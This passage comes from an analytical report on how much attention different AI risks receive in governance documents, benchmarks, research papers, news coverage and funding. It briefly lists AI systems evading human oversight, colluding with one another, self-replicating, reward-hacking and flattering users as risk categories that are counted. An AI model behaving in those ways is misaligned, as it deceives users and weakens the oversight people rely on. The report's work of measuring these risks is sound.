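A more serious problem is that AGORA covers documents that deal directly with AI and usually leaves out general laws that also apply to it. Hung and colleagues found thin coverage of finance and healthcare, but they point out that both are already heavily regulated. The same caution applies to power concentration and environmental harm, since competition law and environmental permits predate AI-specific laws. It applies much less to multi-agent risk, because few older laws cover interactions between autonomous software systems.

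### Where the language model goes wrong

The second-highest figure in the table, for "governance failure", is unreliable. Under the scoring rule, a document covers this risk only if it explains how oversight might fail or become ineffective, so describing an oversight body is not enough. The model often misapplied this rule and credited documents that merely used phrases such as "risk management". The notes to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* therefore rule out concluding that governance failure is among the most covered risks.

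"Competitive dynamics" may have a similar problem. The category covers races between companies or countries that lead them to release unsafe systems. US federal documents often discuss competition with China, usually with the aim of winning it, and a model that gives too much credit for related language could easily mistake such passages for warnings about the race. Hung and colleagues don't test this, but only 16% of the documents in the category describe any measures in detail.

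The model can also miss coverage that exists. CSET's update found that the model recognised an industry mainly when a document named it. If it treats risks the same way, it could overlook a rule against collusion between pricing programs because the rule never mentions multiple agents.

The human check provides little evidence about this. If multi-agent risk appears in nine of 684 documents, six documents picked at random would contain 0.08 examples on average. Unless the researchers chose the six with rare risks in mind, those documents probably contained no example for the model to find or miss. When the MIT AI Risk Initiative published the current figures, it was still working on a systematic validation and relied on spot checks.

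Even so, the broad pattern would hold despite many errors by the model. The model found multi-agent risk in nine documents and overreliance in 82. For multi-agent risk to reach 82 as well, the model would have to have missed 73 documents that mention it, or almost nine in ten. The order within the bottom group is much less certain, because a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about seven spurious documents, which is most of the nine. So it is fairly safe to say that US federal documents rarely mention multi-agent risk, power concentration or AI welfare, but the counts are too uncertain to say much about which of the first two they mention less.

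The results are also largely American. MIT AI Risk Initiative researchers warn that the collection should not be taken to represent AI governance worldwide. The same warning applies to the AI Risk Navigator, a website built by Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (*Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, 2026) that shows each risk's literature, recorded incidents and governance documents side by side. These comparisons may mislead, because each incident appears under only one risk while a governance document can count towards many.

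### Policies that one person scored by hand

Franklin's matrix is a useful comparison because it uses a different taxonomy and a stricter scoring rule. It covers 21 instruments, including the EU's AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and the safety policies of several AI companies. An instrument could earn more than one point out of three only for what it requires, so a statement in a preamble earned one at most.

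The 609 combinations averaged 0.64 out of 3. Only 2% earned all three points, which requires a means of enforcement, and nearly all of those came from the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act. Alignment and control, the best-covered group of risks, averaged 1.04.

Company policies scored much higher than laws on some risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both scored 2.3 for alignment and control and 2.3 for security and conflict, while the AI Act scored 1.3 and 0.5. On economic and systemic risks, Anthropic's policy scored 0.3 and Google DeepMind's scored zero. Franklin concludes that companies address risks when doing so suits their commercial interests and leave out those they help cause, such as market concentration and job losses.

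The scores support only part of this. On governance and institutional risks, the group that includes regulatory capture and the concentration of AI labs, the two company policies scored 1.3 and 1.0 out of three, which is low but well above the average for the whole matrix. Franklin also offers a less suspicious explanation: policies concentrate on risks that their writers already have tools for. For example, a lab can readily run a safety evaluation but cannot set up unemployment insurance. Both explanations predict strong scores for alignment and weak ones for jobs, so the matrix is not enough to choose between them.

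One person did all of this scoring, and there was no second reader to show how often another careful person would disagree. Franklin published the scores with the passages behind them, so anyone can check them. Some of the categories are also questionable. The eleven that scored close to zero include "macroprudential AI regulation" and "crisis coordination mechanisms", which are remedies rather than harms. A government that dealt with the same harm another way would score nothing in those categories.

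### What OpenAI chose to test for

A company's safety policy usually lists the dangers it will test for before releasing a model. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's April 2025 policy with the 24 MIT categories in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. The policy prioritizes capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. By their mapping, it calls for some evaluation in three categories and some research in another three. It permits but does not call for evaluation in the remaining 18, which include power concentration, AI welfare and multi-agent risks.

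They also graded the strength of the policy's language on a scale from "allows" through "encourages" and "requests" to "demands". They found that the policy demands no evaluation of any risk, because OpenAI's chief executive can bypass the process, subject to oversight by a board committee.

The figure of three categories out of 24 makes the policy's coverage look worse than it is. A policy about severe harm has no reason to cover every item on a general list, and the categories match the policy poorly. For example, MIT puts biological weapons and cyberattacks in one category, and "governance failure" counts as a category that OpenAI partly evaluates, which few readers of the policy would expect.

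OpenAI's selection rule gave priority to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Rising inequality will usually fail the last criterion because it builds up slowly and governments can address it afterwards. Multi-agent risk may be too hard to measure. Each criterion is reasonable, but together they exclude most social and economic harms before anyone has discussed a particular one, which is a good example of the mobilization of bias.

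Persuasion also seems to have dropped out. OpenAI had earlier rated its o1 model a "medium" risk for persuasion, but the topic is not among the three priorities of April 2025. The published criteria offer an explanation, but outsiders often have less information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. Without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. The median company in that assessment scored 16% for identifying risks.

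### Exclusion by rule

A coverage score doesn't show whether a subject was left out of a document by oversight or on purpose. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A coder would give the Act a low score on autonomous weapons, even though this exclusion is deliberate. A separate code for "expressly excluded" would fix this and take little work to add.

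The EU's treaties already left national security to the member states, so the exemption is partly older than the debate about AI. But the European Commission's 2021 proposal exempted only military systems, and national governments widened the exemption during the negotiations. That was an open decision about AI, so it was not a nondecision in the original sense. The subject also appears in policy documents elsewhere. In the collection that Hung and colleagues studied, 415 of the 684 US federal documents mention national security, more than mention any other sector.

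The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI caused a sharper dispute. The Code is a voluntary guide to the duties that the Act places on developers of general-purpose models, including extra duties for the most capable models. The Act calls the large-scale harms that these models could cause "systemic risks". *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) lists the four systemic risks that the Code names: harmful manipulation; cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; and loss of control.

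The first draft, in November 2024, had also named large-scale discrimination. The third, in March 2025, moved it to a list of further risks that companies could consider. Civil-society groups and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected because the change seemed to make assessing threats to fundamental rights voluntary. The final version, in July 2025, kept the same four named risks but also tells companies to look for others.

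Dropping a topic between drafts can be a sign of suppression, but here the Act itself gives a reason for the change. It ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, but even a small, old model can discriminate. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, think the mistake lies in this definition. They point out that systemic risk in finance arises from the way institutions affect one another, so that one bank's failure spreads to the next. A definition based on the power of a single model leaves out such interactions. They say the Act therefore overlooks the risks of multi-agent interactions, discrimination at scale and large-scale false output.

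The Act is weak on AI agents for a simpler reason. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before companies had developed and widely deployed agents, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents*. They find that the Act gives little attention to the malicious use of agents, while the later Code requires extensive precautions against it. This looks like the lag that Cobb and Elder described, though the Code has partly made up for it.

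### What public benchmarks test

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. Prandi and colleagues examined how well benchmarks cover the dangers that concern the EU. They searched the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google for the benchmarks these companies report, excluded those that test only coding or mathematics, and selected six, which contain 194,955 questions in total. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify every question by the 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies that the Code tells companies to consider. A question could count towards several of these.

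| What the question tests | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (to present false information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
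| Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI systems | 0 |

The large numbers at the top are partly a result of how the researchers classified questions. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of 115,700 questions based on academic and professional exams. The researchers counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, so they included ordinary history questions as safety tests. Only 738 questions come from TruthfulQA, which is designed to provoke false statements. Nearly all the questions about bias come from a single benchmark.

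The selection of benchmarks also exaggerates the gap. The six benchmarks leave out SecureBio, a biosecurity test that the companies' documents mentioned and that OpenAI and Anthropic both used. The count of only 17 questions on CBRN threats therefore reflects what the six benchmarks cover more than what the companies test.

Prandi and colleagues checked the model's coding against human labels for 597 questions and found a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. That is good agreement, on a far larger sample than the governance project's six documents. But it is little evidence of accuracy on the rare categories, since a sample of that size would usually contain no CBRN questions. The zeros are credible mainly because of the kind of material in the benchmarks, since a set of exam questions is unlikely to include a test of self-replication.

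Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks designed for safety. They grouped them by how much the designers knew about the danger beforehand:

- 170 test for a known type of failure with fixed prompts, such as a standard list of attempts to get harmful instructions out of a model.
- 33 search for new forms of a known problem, for instance by having software generate fresh attacks.
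- Five bring in failures that other branches of machine learning had already documented but safety testers mostly ignored, such as the drop in performance when a model meets unfamiliar data.
- Two can reveal behaviour that nobody had predicted.

This grouping describes how the tests work, not which risks they cover, so a fixed test for self-replication would fall in the first group along with tests for rude language. The figure of 170 therefore doesn't show that any particular risk is neglected, but it does suggest that a risk nobody has named will go unnoticed for longer. Such gaps are harder for readers to spot because only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) specify which risks they leave out. Even fewer, 36, distinguish between degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their grades.

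Some risks will always have few benchmarks because asking a model questions can't measure them. Power concentration, for example, depends on who owns AI systems and what the law lets those owners do. Its absence from benchmarks therefore doesn't show that it is neglected. Governance documents and research papers are a better place to check whether such risks are getting attention.

### Tests that are not public benchmarks

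Developers can reply that their most serious tests were never public benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues accept that companies also commission specialised and often confidential evaluations from outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research, but argue that confidential work doesn't help the public or a regulator hold a company to account. That is a fair point, but confidential tests still count as attention to a risk. There are also good reasons to keep some tests private, since a published set of questions on making pathogens could help people who want to make them, and any published test may end up in a model's training data.

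OpenAI's policy suggests that the reply is right about several of the gaps. The policy's three priorities are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and the six benchmarks have almost no questions on any of them. Anyone who relied on the benchmarks alone would have called these risks neglected while a leading developer was giving them top priority.

The reply is weaker for multi-agent risk. The six benchmarks have no questions on collusion or conflict between AI systems, and according to Coggins and colleagues' mapping, OpenAI's 2025 policy doesn't request any evaluation of these risks either. Private tests may exist, but these documents give no reason to assume they do.

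Newer public benchmarks cover more risks than older ones, but often with few prompts for each. *Design Behaviour Codes (DBCs)* (2026) presents a benchmark that covers 30 types of risk in six clusters: hallucination, bias, malicious use, privacy, robustness and alignment failures. It has 260 hostile prompts, an average of fewer than nine per type. No cluster is devoted to interactions between AI systems, and a prompt to one model can't show whether two pricing agents will collude. LLMArena does test several models together, and it has revealed herding among them. Yu and colleagues cite it as one of the rare benchmarks that can uncover unforeseen behaviour.

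## Measuring attention in research papers, citations and the news

Research papers are another record of attention. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, offers several ways to count them, and each involves choices that can make a risk look more neglected than it is.

### How to count papers

A keyword search is quick and easy to repeat, but it misses papers that describe the same problem in other words and picks up papers that use the same words for something else. For example, a search for "alignment" also finds work on matching up sentences in translated texts. The alternative is classification, where a person or a language model reads each title and abstract and decides what the paper is about. Classification handles differences in vocabulary better, but it takes longer, and the person or model can misjudge a paper.

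Large studies often combine a keyword search with a classifier. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, began with 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences. They kept those containing any of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. A classifier used after a keyword search can't recover papers that the keywords missed.

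Fractional counting divides credit for a paper among institutions according to their share of its authors. If two of four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. This makes comparisons between institutions fairer, but it matters less for judging whether a risk is neglected, because a paper on chatbot addiction counts as attention to that risk whoever wrote it.

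A count of papers measures how much finished work exists on a topic, while a count of citations measures how much other researchers have used that work. The two can differ widely. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) credits Carnegie Mellon University with 878 papers on generative AI and about 17,000 citations, and OpenAI with 64 papers and almost 18,000 citations. A few highly cited papers can strongly affect such totals. The data omit about 13,000 citations of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters. Citations also take years to build up, so a newly noticed risk will have few of them even while many people are working on it. Counting papers is therefore usually the better way to detect neglect.

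Researchers can also map citation networks, which link papers that cite one another, or co-authorship networks, which link people who have written together. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because people cite papers for many reasons, whereas writing one together takes real collaboration. They labelled authors as safety researchers, ethics researchers or mixed, based on the keywords in their papers, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between members of the same group.

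Some of their other results are less striking than they appear. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the link between the fields is fragile. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so the divide explains little of this concentration. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% were mixed. A network like this can suggest that few people will be equipped to study a risk that lies between two fields, but it can't show how many papers that risk gets or should get.

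### Five companies and six universities

Strauss and colleagues, from the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). A keyword filter, with terms such as "bias", "risk" and "evaluation", removed about half. A language model then selected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from the rest and sorted them into eight categories.

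The companies concentrated on alignment, which means getting models to behave as people intend, and on testing and evaluation. Most of this work examined models before release. Research on bias came mainly from universities. The companies published very little on the safety of AI agents, a category that includes interactions between several agents. Safety as a whole still made up about a sixth of their generative AI papers, compared with an eighth of the universities'.

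Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for eight topics they considered high-risk once a system is in everyday use. With fractional counting, they found 67 company papers (4% of the companies' output on generative AI) and 217 university papers (6% of the universities' output).

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Share classed as safety and reliability research |
|---|---|---|---|
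| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Behavioural effects | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Commercial uses, such as advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

The papers on behavioural effects cover topics such as persuasion and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them. None covers addiction or how people form relationships with chatbots. By then, the chatbot company Character.ai faced lawsuits alleging that its bots were addictive by design and had encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them.

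That zero is weaker evidence than it looks. The search terms for behavioural effects were variants of "sycophantic", "addictive" and "persuasive", plus "reward-hacking", which is a fault in how a model learns. None refers to companionship, loneliness or emotional dependence, so a paper about people who fall in love with chatbots would count only if it also used one of the listed terms. The medical terms were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", which would miss a paper that mentions only patients and diagnoses.

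The search also errs in the other direction. Only 18% of the finance papers were classed as safety and reliability research, so most of them were probably about using AI in finance, not about what could go wrong.

The 4% and 6% are also shares of all generative AI research, including papers on making models faster or cheaper, so almost any single concern would look small. Multiplying each row's total by its safety share and adding the results gives about 114 papers, or roughly 16% of the 693 safety and reliability papers (after fractional counting). This makes the neglect look much less severe than 4% does. Individual topics still look neglected, since the same calculation gives only about eight safety papers on behavioural effects in more than five years.

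### Profit, ideology or lack of data

Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on what they call "x-risk" ideology, a focus on existential risk (the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future). They made this explanation more prominent in the peer-reviewed version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026). In its abstract, they attribute the decline in work on problems such as bias to commercial and existential-risk concerns taking precedence. The 2025 abstract only describes the gaps.

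The table gives the commercial explanation some support. Overall, universities published 2.3 papers for every company paper. The ratio was nearly seven on misinformation and about six on medicine, but only 1.2 on accuracy. A company has a reason to study hallucinations because it loses customers when its model makes things up, but it may profit from a chatbot that people find hard to stop using.

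However, universities don't sell chatbots, and they too devoted only 6% of their papers to these topics. If profit were the main cause, the gap between companies and universities would probably be much wider. Strauss and colleagues reply that existential-risk thinking spread from companies to universities through centres such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. But this thinking doesn't clearly discourage research on the neglected topics, because a model that can manipulate people is more dangerous on almost any view of AI risk. One of the few company papers on persuasion that Strauss and colleagues list, a Google DeepMind study of dangerous capabilities, rated persuasion a higher risk than cyberattacks or self-proliferation.

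Using one explanation for companies and another for universities also makes the account hard to refute, as Merelman complained of theories of hidden power. A simpler explanation for the universities is that they lack data. Strauss and colleagues themselves stress that companies hold the records of how people use chatbots and rarely share them. Some of the gap may also exist because papers take time to write, and widespread relationships with chatbots were still fairly new in March 2025.

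The counts fit all of these explanations. To tell them apart, researchers could compare companies that depend on advertising with companies that sell subscriptions, or check whether university research on a topic grows after a company releases data on it.

### Other ways to draw the field

For their 2025 review of 383 safety papers, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for AI papers with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and excluded work that applied only to one narrow domain. They would probably have excluded a study of false statements in hospital records, which Strauss and colleagues would count under a high-risk topic. Papers on noise and outliers were the largest group in the review, probably partly because "robust" is a standard statistical term for methods that tolerate bad data.

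The smallest of the eight groups was undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether an AI agent will accept correction. This group would probably be larger if existential-risk thinking dominated safety research. But the search ended in November 2023 and covered mostly peer-reviewed work, and people who worry about existential risk often publish preprints or write on online forums instead.

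Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) later compared AI safety research with AI ethics research in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They examined 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 AI safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Both fields studied explainability, poor benchmarks and weak governance. But collusion between AI agents and AI that improves itself were almost exclusively safety topics, while almost only ethics researchers studied the unequal effects of environmental damage, the management of workers by algorithm, and people's inability to challenge automated decisions. Counting papers from only one field could therefore make a risk seem ignored when the other field studies it, as with multi-agent risk in a count of ethics papers or environmental harm in a count of safety papers.

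The 2026 study also had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement". The researchers define this as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they gave the label to any paper with a low score, and someone writing about noisy images may have no reason to discuss ethics. When the researchers scored a sample themselves, their agreement with the model was weak, with kappas of 0.48 and 0.38 on the two scales. The kappas rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final figures don't measure independent agreement.

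Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, give an earlier and narrower picture. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024:

- 39% were about improving the human feedback used in training.
- 24% were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model.
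- 13% were about robustness.
- None was about multi-agent safety, although DeepMind had published on interactions between agents in general.

Each paper could go into only one category, so a paper that dealt with multi-agent safety as a secondary topic would not show up.

Delaney and colleagues also considered what companies had to gain from each kind of research, looking at reputation, regulation and whether the work would make products more useful. Companies have a clear incentive to work on the largest category, since training on human feedback also makes chatbots more helpful. Multi-agent safety was one of three areas where they found little or no published work and did not expect the incentives to become much stronger.

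That forecast is more than two years old. Strauss and colleagues' data extend eight months further and also contain little company work on agents. But they took part of their material on OpenAI and Anthropic from the 2024 collection, so their result is not independent confirmation.

### Work that companies do not publish

Counting papers misses research that companies don't publish. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons companies might keep research private. Safety research can also make a model more capable, so publishing it could help competitors. Details of a safeguard can help people get around it, and some results may matter for national security. Researchers may also just not want to write a paper. Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, the reports companies issue with new models, although some of these discuss persuasion.

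Companies probably hold back more of their research on some topics than on others, so counting their papers gives the wrong share for each topic as well as too low a total. Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish, while some research on attacking models is not. Suppose a company runs 20 projects on each topic and publishes 16 on interpretability and four on attacks. A reader who counts its papers will think that it gives interpretability four times as much attention.

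Secrecy also makes trends hard to interpret. Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the company may be withholding research for competitive reasons, and also that it has shifted from pure research towards its Gemini products. Either change would reduce the number of papers, but the company may be paying as much attention to safety as before if it is withholding research, and may be paying less if it has shifted towards products.

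A low count for companies is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than a low count for universities, which have more reason to publish what they find. But this is not evidence that hidden work on addiction or multi-agent risk exists.

### Undone science

A shortage of papers on a topic doesn't show that anybody wants more of them. Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that social movements and civil-society groups consider worthwhile but find unfunded, incomplete or ignored. In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues treat it as part of a "systematic nonproduction of knowledge" in which governments, industry and social movements all play a role. According to *Symposium*, an article on reproductive medicine, such gaps often exist alongside plentiful industry-funded research that supports the safety and effectiveness of the same technology.

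Rare diseases are an example of a gap that people narrowed. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* describes how mainstream medicine and drug companies long neglected them, until patient associations won them medical, political and public attention. It lists lack of profit and excessive cost among the usual reasons research goes undone.

The idea of undone science adds a useful test because it requires evidence of demand, such as a petition or a rejected grant proposal. For relationships with chatbots, the lawsuits against Character.ai are close to such evidence, although people who sue a company are not necessarily asking for research. The test works badly for AI welfare, since the possible victims cannot ask for anything. If no organised group cares about a risk, there may be nobody to call for research on it, and it will fall outside the definition even if there are no papers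 on it. Undone science is therefore more useful for finding gaps that some group has already noticed than for finding risks that no group has taken up.

### AI risks in the news

News coverage is closer to the public agenda than research is. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to summarise the harms described in English-language news articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They found 47,731 harms in 16,312 articles from 27 countries.

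| Type of risk | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, political deception |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Loss of privacy, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Overreliance, emotional harm, loss of creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual deepfakes, harassment |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

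An article could count towards several types of risk. Existential risk was a small part of the coverage, so it did not dominate the news, though it may still have affected research budgets. Environmental harm had the smallest share of the six types. Societal risks came first in every region, but the regions differed on the other types. Content safety reached 15.6% in the Middle East, about twice its share in North America.

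The table leaves out risks that the model classified badly. Allaham and colleagues sorted the harms into 12 broad types but reported only the six for which the model found at least 70% of the cases that human coders had identified. The types they dropped include "structure and power", so the study cannot show whether the news neglects power concentration.

The human coders started from a taxonomy based on government and company policies and had to add 16 categories, including existential and environmental risks, authoritarian use of AI, overreliance, and mental and emotional harm. Allaham and colleagues conclude that the news covers risks that frameworks and safety benchmarks give less prominence. That is true of the taxonomy they started from, but the MIT list already has categories for environmental harm, overreliance and power concentration. A better example of what the news adds is damage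 to journalism itself, which has no category of its own on the MIT list, though journalists have an obvious interest in raising it.

A second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), applied the seven domains of the MIT list to 12,385 articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The language model did much better with these broad domains. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 44.6% of South African articles but only 25.1% of Israeli ones. Human-computer interaction, the domain that includes overreliance, received the least coverage overall. Misinformation was the least common domain in the research behind the MIT list, but in the news it ranked ahead of human-computer interaction and privacy.

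However, measuring coverage by broad domain hides the risks that are covered least. About a fifth of American articles covered AI system safety and failures, a domain that includes multi-agent risk and AI welfare, but the figure would be the same if no journalist had ever mentioned either.

Both studies also cover only free articles in English, and neither includes Latin America. They use the same news database and period, so they probably share many articles, which makes their agreement on broad patterns only weak replication.

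Coverage also varied with outlets' political leaning. In the 27-country study, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% of articles against 6.8%) and environmental risk less often (0.7% against 2.4%). In the six-country study, the researchers compared American outlets using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 36.7% of articles from left-leaning outlets and 25.7% from right-leaning ones, while discrimination and toxicity appeared in 24.9% and 36.1%, respectively.

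Right-leaning outlets paid more attention to discrimination than left-leaning ones, but they often covered a different kind. Allaham and colleagues found them reporting that AI systems were biased against conservatives, or that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman, Porcha Woodruff, after a facial recognition error. These stories all count as attention to the same risk, although more coverage of one kind does little for people who worry about the other.

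## Mapping who pays for attention and who would gain from it

A funding map records who pays for work on each AI risk, and how much. A constituency table lists who would have a reason to pay. Together they can show that a risk lacks a funded constituency, but further tests are needed to show that the lack of money explains the lack of attention.

### How to build a funding map

The work has five steps:

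1. List the funders, including foundations, wealthy individuals, governments and companies. Leaving out one type of funder makes the risks it cares about look unfunded.
2. Collect their grants. Record the recipient, the date, the amount, and whether the funder has paid the money or only promised it.
3. Assign each grant to one or more risks, using the same taxonomy as for laws or papers.
4. Divide the grants that serve several risks, using a rule chosen beforehand.
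5. Remove money that appears twice.

Public grant databases are often incomplete. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety work, announced a $160 million grant that is missing from its database, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The database listed about $287 million for 2026, so this grant would raise the total by more than half.

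The rule for dividing grants among risks can change which risk appears least funded. Suppose funders make three grants. The first gives $10 million to a laboratory that mainly studies whether AI systems pursue their own goals, but also studies how several systems interact. The second gives $4 million for work on power concentration, and the third gives $2 million for work on multi-agent risk. The table shows each risk's funding, in millions of dollars, under four rules.

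| Rule | AI pursuing its own goals | Power concentration | Multi-agent risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the main topic | 10 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Equal split | 5 | 4 | 7 | 16 |
| Full credit to every topic | 10 | 4 | 12 | 26 |
| Laboratory's own budget (90% to the main topic) | 9 | 4 | 3 | 16 |

Multi-agent risk ranks last under the first and fourth rules and first under the other two. Power concentration gets $4 million under every rule, yet it ranks second under two and last under two. Full credit also adds up to $26 million, although the funders gave only $16 million. The laboratory's budget is the best guide, but someone mapping the funding often has only a title and a short description. Trying at least two rules and relying only on rankings that hold under all of them is then sensible.

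Money that passes through several organisations is easy to count twice. Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes grants of its own. Recipients' announcements can also lead to double counting. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the research organisation FAR.AI received commitments of over $30 million during 2025, and that its supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Adding this sum to those funders' own totals would count the same money again. To avoid this, the mapmaker can count each dollar only when it reaches the organisation that spends it.

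The error can be large for political committees. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) list the income of two related American election committees. Together they had raised $29.2 million by the end of September 2026, but about 95% of it came from sister organisations, so adding up what every group in the network raised would count most of the committees' money at least twice.

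### Foundations and private donors

Manifund, an online funding platform, lists the main funders of AI safety, including itself. The table gives its estimates in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
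| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |

These add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, before removing double counting. Funding is growing, but probably by less than the difference between these totals, because many of the 2026 figures are targets. Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million goal. Coefficient Giving's billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and Macroscopic's figure covers all its focus areas, including animal welfare.

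The field also has fewer independent donors than the list implies, so funding is even more concentrated by donor than by organisation. Coefficient Giving, which is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, accounted for 72% of the 2025 total. Moskovitz is also giving $29 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, and said he would give about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons.

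Anyone who maps only the safety funders will underestimate the money behind several social risks, because they will miss foundations that care more about present harms, such as discrimination and bad working conditions. In October 2025 ten of these foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, announced the Humanity AI coalition, which plans to spend $500 million over five years on subjects such as democracy, education and work. That is about $100 million a year, as much as Macroscopic or Astralis expects to give in 2026.

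None of these totals is broken down by risk, so anyone mapping the funding would have to read hundreds of grants to find out how much goes to, say, surveillance.

### Governments, companies and company foundations

Government money is hard to separate from private money because the two often share a fund. The UK's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million from the government. It runs the Alignment Project, a pool of more than £27 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. The project's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and Schmidt Sciences, but nobody has published how much each contributed. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million each for work on making AI systems understandable, controllable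 and robust.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could become one of the largest funders. By late September 2026 it had announced $815 million of commitments across all its programmes, including medical research, and had paid out nearly $200 million. In June it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological threats, cyberattacks, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. It had not published a list of those grants by November, so outsiders cannot yet tell how it divided the money among the four subjects.

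Some companies give computing power instead of cash. In October 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, promised computing time that it valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. This figure can't be compared directly with a cash grant, because it depends on the price Nvidia puts on its own product.

The largest gap in any funding map is spending inside AI companies. Their accounts don't show how much they spend on each risk, and grant databases don't cover their staff. If one company employed 100 safety researchers at a full cost of $1 million each a year, it would spend more on safety than any funder in the table gave in 2025 except Coefficient Giving. A funding map can therefore show that a risk lacks outside money, but not that companies are ignoring it.

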